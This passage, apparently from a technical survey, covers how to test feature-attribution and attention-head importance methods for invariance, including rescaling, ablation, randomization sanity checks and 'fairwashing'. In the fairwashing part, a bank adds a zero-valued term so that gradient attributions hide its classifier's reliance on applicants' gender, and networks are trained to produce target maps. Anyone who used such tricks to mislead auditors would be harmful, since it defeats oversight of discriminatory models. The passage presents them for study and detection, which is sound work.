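Gradient Shap's low scores are harder to interpret. The method evaluates gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, so with a baseline of zeros and no added noise, its average over many draws approaches integrated gradients, which is equivariant. Its low scores may therefore come mostly from using too few draws. A simple control is to run the method twice on the same untransformed input, since the symmetry can't cause any difference between those two maps.

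For methods that return lists of training examples, invariance depended on what the method used. Influence functions and TracIn, which use the training loss, were invariant throughout. The architecture guarantees this by keeping the model invariant when the weights change slightly, which is necessary because both methods differentiate the loss with respect to the weights.

SimplEx and representation similarity instead compare activations inside the network, and the two concept methods train small classifiers on those activations. All four were invariant only when applied to layers that were themselves invariant. In a convolutional network, activations before the final pooling move when the input moves, so a classifier trained on them can learn where a concept usually appears. *Probing the Probes* (2025) removes this dependence on position by giving each channel the same weight at every position,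 which is equivalent to pooling first.

### Averaging over the group

Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a remedy for explanations that should be invariant but aren't. It averages the explanations of all transformed copies:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g e(gx)

Transforming x first only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same. They tested this averaging with the concept methods on heartbeat and clothing data. Invariance rose steadily as they included more transformations and was perfect with the whole group. The averaged result has a slightly different meaning, because for a concept it is the share of transformed copies in which the classifier detects the concept. They recommend using a method that is invariant by design if one exists.

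An attribution map needs an extra step, because each map has to move back to the original position before averaging:

(1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ e(gx)

In the three-number example, the maps become (3, 1, −1), (3, −2, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their average is (2, 0, 1), which is also the map for the baseline (1, 1, 1). For any invariant model, averaging integrated gradients this way gives the same result as keeping the input fixed and averaging over all transformed versions of the baseline. Without the extra step, the average is (2, 2, −1) for every cyclic order of the input, so it can't show which number mattered.

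Recent methods for vision transformers use the same average, although their transformations don't form a group. These networks cut an image into square patches, which often leaves a grid pattern in attribution maps. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) averages maps over 50 copies of the image with small random rotations, shifts and noise. It also drops the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights and other input-dependent factors.

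On a test of whether the highest-scoring location falls on the right object, DAVE scored 65.76% on the transformer DeiT-III, against 53.84% for the next best method. On ViT-B, its lead was smaller, at 60.19% to 58.40%. These scores measure the whole method, not the averaging alone. *Playing the network backward* (2026) adopts the averaging step as an option but doesn't claim exact equivariance, because its transformations don't form a group.

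Cleaner maps aren't necessarily more faithful. If the transformer responds differently to an object that straddles two patches, the grid pattern partly reflects the model's behavior, and averaging hides it.

### Interchangeable parts of a graph

Equivariance also forces symmetric parts of a graph to have tied scores. For example, some molecules have two identical nitro groups in symmetric positions. Swapping the groups leaves the graph unchanged, so an equivariant method must give both the same scores. But users of graph explanations usually see only the k highest-scoring edges, and that list may have room for only one of the groups.

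Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) examined 25 such molecules in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*. Integrated gradients split its attribution evenly between the two groups, but in 6 molecules the ten highest-scoring edges included exactly one of the groups. The software's edge storage order determined which one. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%.

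GNNExplainer, which searches for important edges by optimization, wasn't equivariant even before the cut. For one molecule it gave the two groups scores of 3.515 and 1.198, although the model's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were identical.

Such symmetries are common. In the Mutagenicity dataset, 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules have at least one. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting all interchangeable edges together. On a smaller set of molecules, this added an average of 0.43 edges to each explanation. A tester should compare the explanations shown to the user as well as the raw scores, because a method can have a perfect equivariance score and still produce an arbitrary list of edges.

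### Has the map changed, or the model?

Most image networks are only roughly invariant to shifts, partly because they skip positions to save computation. A layer that keeps the first and third of four values turns (0, 4, 0, 0) into (0, 0), but turns the shifted signal (0, 0, 4, 0) into (0, 4). Zero padding and position encodings also break the symmetry.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured how often the transformer XCiT-Small kept its prediction after a random cyclic shift by whole pixels. The standard version kept it for 91.4% of images, and a version with adaptive sampling kept it for 100%. The adaptive version suits an exact test, but only with whole-pixel shifts, because it kept its prediction for 94.0% of images after half-pixel shifts.

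Unlike a cyclic shift, a real camera movement removes one column of pixels from the picture and adds a new one, so the transformation can't be undone. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that at least one realistic one-pixel shift changed ResNet50's predicted class for about 14% of images. The rate was about 7% for DINOv2, a much larger model, and still about 3% for a network designed to ignore cyclic shifts.

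An unchanged prediction doesn't guarantee an unchanged gradient. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that as a WideResNet trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They measured the model's invariance by the cosine similarity of its class probabilities, which can hide changes in the logits. Even so, they rightly warn that a method's score on an exactly invariant model doesn't predict its score on a nearly invariant one.

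They also expect a faithful explanation to keep a high score when the model is nearly invariant. This is doubtful, because a small variation in the output can have a steep gradient. Running the forward check on x and gx shows whether the outputs differ, but not how much of a change in the map is due to that difference.

For methods that use only outputs and gradients, a wrapper can separate the two causes. Let f_g be the model that first applies g to its input and then runs f. The tester makes two comparisons:

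- **Effect of the model:** explain f and f_g at the same input x, with the same baseline. Any difference comes from the model's response to the transformation.
- **Effect of the method:** explain f at gx, move the map back, and compare it with the map of f_g at x. Both maps describe the same computation, so any difference comes from the method, its baseline or its random numbers.

By the chain rule, the second difference is always zero for plain gradients if g only rearranges pixels, and for integrated gradients if g also leaves the baseline unchanged. When Crabbé and van der Schaar ran the STL10 network on another set of photographs, CINIC-10, integrated gradients scored 0.87 under quarter turns and reflections. These transformations leave the all-zero baseline unchanged, so the entire shortfall from 1 comes from the network.

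Another option is to make the model exactly invariant before the test. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) describes how to give a trained model a symmetry by averaging its outputs over the group. For a classifier, the tester would average the logits over all transformed copies of the input and explain that average. A failure then suggests a fault in the attribution method, but the maps describe the averaged model, not the original.

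If the model causes the instability, a smoother attribution method is the wrong remedy. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, note that a network can keep its label after a flip or rotation while relying on a different part of the image, and that a faithful map should show this. They therefore retrain the network to use corresponding regions before and after the transformation. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 0.28 percentage points and raised the stability of its attributions from 0.14 to 0.27, though the regions still matched poorly.

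## Testing importance scores for parts of a transformer

Researchers also give importance scores to the internal parts of a network. In a transformer, these are usually attention heads, which combine information from different words or image patches. Engineers may use the scores to decide which heads to prune, or delete, to make a model smaller. Researchers may also use them to find a circuit, the small set of parts that produces a particular behaviour.

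Many of these scores use gradients with respect to the weights, which can differ between networks that compute the same function even though the input gradients can't. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim checked the input gradients by rewriting the weights in every attention layer of a vision transformer. The pixel gradients for 32 images changed by at most 0.79%, which is small enough to be rounding error.

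A weight gradient depends on how the network stores the weight, just as an input gradient depends on the feature's unit of measurement. If a tester multiplies a stored weight by ten and adds a later step that divides by ten, the output stays the same but the gradient is a tenth as large.

### Rescaling an attention head

An attention head multiplies each word's vector x by a matrix of query weights, W_Q, and a matrix of key weights, W_K. How much word i attends to word j depends on the dot product

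(xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K)

Suppose a tester multiplies an attention head's query weights by a positive number c and divides its key weights by c, scaling any biases the same way. The two factors cancel in the dot product, so the model's outputs stay the same.

The gradients do change. Call the new weights U = cW_Q and V = W_K/c. In terms of these, the loss is L(U/c, cV), and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂U = (1/c) ∂L/∂W_Q  and  ∂L/∂V = c ∂L/∂W_K

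The length of the query gradient is therefore multiplied by 1/c and that of the key gradient by c. The same rewrite works for a head's value and output weights, and in most newer language models. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains that heads sharing one set of keys and values need a common factor.

In a small example, two heads each have one query weight q and one key weight k, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in either head's product qk. The gradient for q is then k, and the gradient for k is q. Each head's raw score is the norm of its two gradients, √(q² + k²). The tester rescales only head B, with c = 4.

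| | Head A | Head B | Head B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights q and k | 4 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 8 and 0.5 |
| Product qk | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradients for q and k | 3 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 8 |
| Raw score | 5 | 2.83 | 8.02 |

Head A scores higher than head B in the original model but lower in the rescaled one. An engineer who deletes the lower-scoring head would delete B from the original model and A from the rescaled one, although both models compute the same function.

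### Any ranking is possible

Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of any number of heads. If a head's query and key gradients have lengths g_Q and g_K, its raw score after rescaling is

√(g_Q²/c² + c²g_K²)

A head's score can be as low as √(2g_Qg_K) and has no upper limit. The tester finds the largest of the heads' minimum scores, picks target scores above it in the desired order, and solves for each head's c. In the example, the minimum scores are 4.90 for A and 2.83 for B, so both heads can reach any score above 4.90. The proof requires that the tester can rescale each head separately and that every head has a nonzero gradient for both matrices.

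Kim used this construction to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and no logit moved by more than 0.00001.

### The audit

The theorem shows what a determined tester can do, but not how much a ranking changes under rescalings that nobody designed to reverse it. Kim measured this with an audit in four steps:

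1. Rescale the model and run the forward check, recording the largest logit difference and the share of predictions that change. If the check fails, stop.
2. Score the heads in both versions and record the rank correlation and the overlap between the top k heads.
3. Use each set of scores to make a decision, such as which heads to prune, and record how much the decisions and the resulting accuracies differ.
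4. Repeat the comparison with a score that should be unaffected.

The main experiment consisted of 66 audits on four kinds of text classifier. Each audit rescaled the 12 heads of one layer by factors from 0.125 to 10. No predictions changed, but the median overlap between the top three heads by raw score before and after rescaling was only 1/3. Two random choices of three heads out of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average, so the typical overlap was little better than chance.

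Fixed thresholds on gradient length have the same problem. Some privacy-preserving training methods shrink a training example's gradient if it exceeds a set length. In the median audit, rescaling moved 20.8% of the examples across the threshold.

The largest difference in accuracy came from ELECTRA, a text classifier that Kim tested on film-review sentences. Kim rescaled the query and key weights in every layer and ranked all 144 heads by raw gradient in both the original and rescaled versions. Removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads reduced accuracy from 95.18% to 50.92% when the ranking came from the original version, but only to 94.84% when it came from the rescaled version. An untrained DistilBERT classifier also scored 50.92% on these sentences, so the badly pruned network may have been predicting the same class every time.

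The two lists of removed heads shared 18 of their 22 heads. The original version's list included every head in the final layer, while the rescaled version's left out two of them. Across 14 audits of this kind, no other pair of lists overlapped more, so a large overlap doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. The rescaled version's list was better by luck, because the rescaling wasn't meant to improve the ranking.

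### Milder rescaling and language models

Factors from 0.125 to 10 are a deliberate stress test. The average top-three overlap for DistilBERT was 0.51 over this full range and 0.79 with factors between 0.5 and 2. The table shows how mild rescaling of the value and output weights affected pruning decisions in other models. Kim removed either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring 15% of heads. The overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

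| Model and task | Heads removed | Overlap | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | lowest | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | highest | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, question answering | lowest | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| RoBERTa, question answering | highest | 0.42 | 18.47 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | lowest | 0.63 | 17.89 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | highest | 0.33 | 7.35 |
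| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | lowest | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | highest | 0.52 | 4.35 |

The lists changed in every case, but the accuracy gap was often below one point. Similar accuracy after pruning is therefore weak evidence that two versions identify the same heads as important.

Kim also audited three language models that predict the next token. With the strong rescaling, the median top-three overlap was 1/3 for GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, and 1/2 for TinyLlama. In one layer of GPT-2-medium, pruning three heads based on the original version's scores removed a completely different set from pruning based on the rescaled version's. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, rose from 46.75 before pruning to 46.92 with the original version and 50.09 with the rescaled one, so this time the original version gave the better result.

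Stronger rescaling doesn't necessarily widen the gap in perplexity between the two versions. When Kim removed the highest-scoring heads from GPT-2-large, the gap was 18.27 under mild rescaling and 7.52 under the strongest. The overlap between the lists, however, fell steadily from 0.37 to 0.19 as rescaling got stronger.

### Does anyone rescale models like this?

Compression tools routinely rescale weights. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, and it loses less precision when related groups of weights have similar ranges, so some tools multiply one matrix by a factor and divide its neighbour by the same factor to compensate. If an engineer then prunes the model by its weight gradients, the rescaling can change which heads are removed. Kim's audits used chosen factors, not the output of a real compression tool, so they don't show how often this happens.

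Other tools rotate a model's internal vectors. *GaugeQuant* (2026), for example, describes rotating each head's value weights and undoing the rotation in the output weights. As with embeddings, a rotation doesn't change gradient lengths, so it can change the scores of individual dimensions within a head but not a ranking of whole heads by raw score.

Uncompressed models are much less of a concern. Kim measured how far eight public checkpoints were from having paired matrices of equal size. Balancing every pair required factors only between 0.837 and 1.077, a much narrower range than even the mild test used. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs hardly changed its balance.

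### Scores that survive rescaling

One remedy is to multiply the length of each weight matrix by the length of its gradient. Rescaling multiplies one length by c and the other by 1/c, so the product stays the same. Another is to balance the model first by choosing c so that the two paired matrices have equal lengths, and then to use the ordinary gradient. Kim also derives a score from the gradient with respect to the combined matrix W_QW_Kᵀ, counting only changes that matrices of that size can produce. Here are the results for the two-head example:

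| Score | Head A | Head B | Head B, rescaled | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 5 | 2.83 | 8.02 | rotation |
| Weight length times gradient length | 16.97 | 5.66 | 5.66 | rotation, one factor per head |
| Gradient after balancing | 4.90 | 2.83 | 2.83 | rotation, one factor per head |
| Gradient of the combined matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 | any invertible mixing of the head's dimensions |

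Rescaling doesn't change any of the last three scores, but they give different results for the heads. By weight times gradient, A is three times as important as B, while the combined matrix gives them equal scores.

The most direct remedy is ablation, or removing a head and measuring how much the model's output changes. It requires a separate run of the model for each head but doesn't use weight gradients. In all 66 audits, ablation, balancing and weight times gradient each gave the same top three heads in both versions.

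Balancing gives the two ELECTRA versions the same pruning list, but Kim warns that the list may not be good. The original ELECTRA was already nearly balanced, so the shared list probably resembles the one that left the model with 50.92% accuracy after pruning.

In a milder case, Kim removed 28 of RoBERTa's 144 heads over four rounds and measured accuracy on a paraphrase task. With raw gradients, accuracy was 89.22% in the original version and 89.95% in the rescaled one. With balancing, it was 88.24% in both. The two methods differ by only four and seven of the 408 test examples, so the results don't show that balancing is worse, but they don't suggest that it helps accuracy either.

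Ablation also assumes that a part is still the same part after the rewrite. This assumption fails for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores a change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. Each column of B and its matching row of A form one component. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the product unchanged but can change the components. Kim proves that, depending on G, deleting "component 1" can change the product by any amount above a fixed minimum.

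### What replaces an ablated head

Ablation usually replaces a head's output with zeros. Rescaling the head doesn't affect the resulting importance score, because c times zero is still zero, but a constant shift can. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so adding the same vector to all its values adds a constant to its output. The tester can subtract that constant in the layer's output bias to keep the model's function the same.

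Suppose a head contributes 5 to the output on one sentence and 7 on another. The tester subtracts 6 from the head's contribution on every sentence and adds 6 to the bias. The head now contributes −1 and 1, but its contribution plus the 6 added to the bias is still 5 and 7.

| Replacement for the head's output | Totals, original model | Totals, shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
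| The head's average | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

Replacing the head's output with zeros makes the head seem to account for all of the original model's output but very little of the shifted model's. Replacing it with its average gives the same result in both models, because the average shifts with the head's output, just as a moving baseline shifts with the data.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise describes zero as an arbitrary value for a model's activations. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that replacing a head's output with its average removes only the variation between inputs, while replacing it with zeros removes the average too. In that study's preliminary tests, replacing outputs with averages often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

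The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average doesn't always matter much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for maths problems lowered its performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Both tests used the same five heads, so they don't show whether the two methods would rank heads alike.

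Where the tester inserts the zeros matters too. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that was supposed to remove a head from GPT-2 small but zeroed part of the layer's output after the output weights had mixed all the heads. On a simple copying task, its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

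The faulty code would pass Kim's audit perfectly. Rescaling a head leaves the layer's output unchanged, so zeroing part of that output has the same effect in the original and rescaled models.

### Scores for finding circuits

Most circuit-finding methods use activations, the numbers a network computes along the way, instead of weights. Attribution patching compares two prompts that differ in some relevant detail, such as a name. For an activation h, its score is

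(h on the first prompt − h on the second) × ∂L/∂h

where L is usually the difference between two logits. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use this score as a baseline, along with a version based on integrated gradients. The second prompt acts as a baseline that changes with the model, so rescaling and constant shifts both cancel. The method that Arora and colleagues propose learns which activations it can swap between the two prompts without changing the answer, and it is unaffected for similar reasons.

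*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) gives a common pruning score that multiplies a head's activation by its gradient, without subtracting anything from the activation. Like gradient times input, this score passes the rescaling test but fails the constant-shift test. With a gradient of 1, the head in the last example would have an average score of 6 in the original model and 1 in the shifted one.

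The algebra gives these predictions for the value and output weights:

| Score | Rescaling a head | Moving a constant into the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight gradient | changes | changes |
| Weight length times gradient length | same | changes |
| Activation times gradient | same | changes |
| Attribution patching | same | same |
| Ablation with zeros | same | changes |
| Ablation with the average | same | same |
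| Variance of the activation | changes | same |

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling ReLU units can produce any ranking of them by variance. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights cancels the scaling.

Scores for queries and keys are easier to make invariant, because rescaling the queries and keys leaves the attention weights unchanged. *AtP* (2024) describes a variant of attribution patching that scores a query or key by the change it causes in the attention weights, multiplied by the gradient with respect to those weights. Rescaling changes neither factor, so the score stays the same.

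*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses weight gradients to find circuits. It computes the gradients of each head's value and output weights over many prompts, finds the main directions in which a layer's gradients vary, and scores each head by its share of those directions. Making one head's output weights smaller and its value weights larger would increase the gradient of its output weights, and with it the head's share, so the ranking should depend on how the weights are scaled.

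The method still worked well on GPT-2 small as trained. Its ten top-ranked heads for one task all belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had identified. Ranking the heads by the length of the same gradients did about as badly as ranking them at random, even though nobody had rescaled the model.

Attribution patching passes both tests in the table, but its score for a head can still be wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a GPT-2 head that ranked 7th when researchers actually swapped its activations between prompts. Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4, so it ranked the head 27th.

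## What a pass or a failure proves

An attribution method can pass every test in the previous sections and still be useless. Suppose a method gives every feature a score of 1, whatever the model and the input. Its map stays the same when the tester shifts the data, rescales a feature, merges two layers or adds the same amount to every logit. It also passes the symmetry tests, because a uniform map looks the same after any rearrangement. A user who needs a certain invariance needs a method that passes the test for it, but passing doesn't show that the scores are right.

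### Guided Backprop's missing credit

Guided Backprop is a less artificial example. It passes the constant-shift test because it doesn't multiply by the input's value. But consider its scores for one of the two networks in the 2017 counterexample:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2, so the output depends on x₂. The backward signal that reaches x₂'s ReLU is −1, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, x₂ therefore gets a score of zero for every input. The table shows the results of a constant-shift test with m = (−1, −1).

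| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Guided Backprop | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The tester compares the two columns, and Guided Backprop makes the same mistake in both.

A separate axiom, sensitivity, rules out this mistake. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The input (3, 1) and the baseline (3, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are 1 and 2, so Guided Backprop violates the axiom by giving x₂ a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₂ the whole difference of −1, because x₁ equals its baseline value. The plain gradient gets this example right but violates sensitivity when the output differs from the baseline's and the function is flat at the input.

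### Changing the function instead

The reverse experiment catches methods that ignore the model. The tester changes the function and checks whether the map changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input, and compares the attribution maps at each stage. The paper's largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, took 17 stages. The label test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

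The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed the weight test because its map hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify as passing or failing. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop for integrated gradients after randomizing only the last layer.

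Both methods multiply by pixel values, which the tester didn't change, so on MNIST any two maps share the same blank background. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as passing, which is accurate only if the user keeps the signs.

Invariance tests and randomization tests catch opposite faults:

| Method | Constant shift | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 1 for every feature | passes | fails |
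| New random noise on every run | fails | passes |
| Guided Backprop | passes | failed in 2018 |
| Gradient times input | fails | passes only with signed scores |
| Gradient | passes | passes |

Even passing both tests isn't enough, since the gradient passes both and still violates sensitivity. A NIPS reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) noted that the checks can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones.

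### Criticism of the randomization tests

Another reviewer doubted the label test because the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image, so similar maps aren't necessarily a mistake.

A similar objection applies to the weight test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else in the image, and a trained network should respond to it too. A method can therefore produce similar maps for both networks even though it uses the model.

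Researchers designed tasks on which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one had to differ. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backprop's map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both pictures. Guided Backprop therefore depends on the model, at least on these tasks. The evidence is a handful of maps compared by eye, but a few clear cases are enough to refute a claim that its maps never depend on the model.

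Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the use of the weight test to rank methods. A common measure of similarity between two maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes their covariance. Two maps of unrelated noise have almost no covariance, so a method that produces noisy maps, such as the gradient of a deep network, scores well because of the noise.

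Randomizing from the output backwards also leaves a lot of the network in place. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random. Strong activations tend to stay influential too. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of equal size, and a neuron combines them with random weights. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after this randomization.

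Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the weight test. Occlusion isn't a perfect standard either, but they sensibly recommend using the weight test to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

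Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their version, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and it randomizes from the input upwards. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise probably explains only part of the gap.

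Efficient MPRT measures how disordered a map's scores are, using the entropy of their histogram, and checks whether the disorder rises when all the network's weights are randomized. It does not compare maps pixel by pixel. No attribution method did best on all four combinations of network and dataset. The measure assumes that a random network should have a more disordered map, which is debatable, because a random network still computes a definite function and could have a simple correct map.

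Researchers still rank methods by their scores on the test, despite the criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary check, but still takes its own methods' low similarity scores as evidence that the methods depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights.

Researchers have also applied the idea to evaluation metrics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a language model's activations into separate features, with versions in which key parts stay frozen at random values. If the frozen versions score nearly as well on a metric, a high score on that metric is poor evidence that training found real features.

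### Diagnosing a failure

When a map changes in an invariance test, the attribution method is only one possible cause. The tester should first run the method twice on the same model and input, since a method that uses random numbers may produce a different map each time. If the two maps match, the tester should work through the checks below in order, because an early mistake can look like a later one.

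| Check | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the two models' outputs differ? | The pair is invalid. Repair it and repeat the test. |
| 2. Did the baseline stay fixed when the data moved? | Convert the baseline and repeat the test. |
| 3. Are the two sets of scores in different units? | Convert the scores to one unit and compare again. |
| 4. Does the method use layers that the tester rewrote? | The scores partly describe the network's structure. Decide whether the user wants that. |
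| 5. Does the change remain without any of these explanations? | The method depends on something irrelevant to the user's question. |

Check 1, the forward check, also has to cover the baseline and any noisy copies. If the outputs differ on any of these inputs, both attribution maps may be correct.

The café's temperature scores show how the order works. The integrated gradients score changes between Celsius and kelvin because the baseline stayed at the number 10, so its diagnosis ends at check 2. The gradient has no baseline and changes between Celsius and Fahrenheit only because the unit changes, so its diagnosis ends at check 3.

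Gradient times input on the shifted MNIST digits reaches check 5 because the outputs match, the method has no baseline to move, a shift doesn't change the unit, and both networks have the same layers. The remaining explanation is that the attributions depend on which shade of grey the file format stores as 0.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar order for cases where two methods disagree about one model. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then compares their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and then measures each method's approximation error using more computation. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these steps.

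A failure at check 5 proves that at most one of the two maps is right. A single pair can't show how often or how badly the method fails. Whether to drop the method depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues note that every explanation method has some invariances, and that a user can safely reject a method whose invariances are incompatible with the task. The same reasoning applies to a missing invariance, so gradient times input remains usable when the user wants zero as a feature's reference value.

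### Models that agree only on the data

In most of the pairs so far, the two models agree on every possible input. Two models can also agree on all realistic inputs but differ on others. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that x₂ = x₁ always holds. The three models below give the same output for every example in the data, so we can't distinguish them with any training or test set drawn from it.

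| Model | Output at (3, 3) | Gradient | Gradient times input | Output at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁ | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| G = x₂ | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| H = 1001x₁ − 1000x₂ | 3 | (1001, −1000) | (3003, −3000) | 3003 |

The gradient measures how the output changes when one feature changes and the other doesn't, which never happens in this data. If both features rise together by 1, all three outputs rise by 1. Training determines the slope along the line x₂ = x₁ but not the slope across it, and the separate scores depend on both slopes. In this example, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) give the same scores as gradient times input.

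In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version. They assume the data varies in only d independent directions within a space of D features. Then, for any classifier and any target map the designer chooses, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all the data but has a gradient map close to the target. With suitably scaled scores, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, which is small when d is much smaller than D.

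Their tabular example is a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times the income. It then adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. For a woman with an income of 1 in the bank's scaled units, gradient times input gives:

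| Feature | Original classifier | Altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0 | −400 |
| Sum | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The score for gender is still there, but it looks negligible beside the other two. An auditor who knows that income and tax are linked can easily undo the trick by adding their scores. The sum is 0.1, as in the original, and gender again dominates.

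On the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, Anders and colleagues trained a second network to copy the original network's outputs while producing attribution maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network produced misleading maps for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

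The mean squared difference between the two networks' probabilities was around 10⁻³, or roughly 0.03 for a typical probability. That is far more than rounding error, so this pair would fail a strict forward check even on ordinary test images. The bank's pair would pass on any real applicant and fail only on made-up inputs.

### Is such a pair a fair test?

Comparing attributions for F and G isn't a fair test of implementation invariance, because F and G are different functions. F never uses x₂ and G never uses x₁, so a method that gives them different attributions to reflect this is correct.

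Even if no current data reveals the difference, it can matter in practice when conditions change. If the tax rate fell to 0.3, the bank's extra term would be 100 for the applicant above. The original classifier would still give her a 31% chance of approval, while the altered one would approve her with near certainty.

But many users only want to know about realistic inputs, and for those users F and G are the same model. Some methods treat F and G alike. Anders and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points away from the data, which leaves (½, ½) for all three models in the first table. For real images, they have to estimate the data's directions, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR10. Sarpong and Commey describe another option, conditional Shapley values, which replace a missing feature with its expected values given the features that are present. Here, each feature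 determines the other, so if the average output is 0, each gets 1.5 at (3, 3) under every model.

These methods unavoidably give x₂ credit in F, which doesn't use it. Suppose a method gives equal maps to models that agree on the data, and gives zero to any feature a model doesn't use. Then x₂ must score zero because F doesn't use it, and x₁ must score zero because G doesn't use it, so the scores can't add up to the output of 3. A user has to give up one of three properties: equal maps for models that agree on the data, zero scores for unused features, or completeness (scores that add up to the output).

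A pair of models that agrees only on the data is therefore a fair test of a claim about realistic inputs, such as an auditor's claim that a map shows which facts drive a bank's decisions. The bank example refutes that claim for gradient times input. It doesn't show that the method misdescribes the altered classifier, which does have enormous weights on income and tax.

### What a study should report

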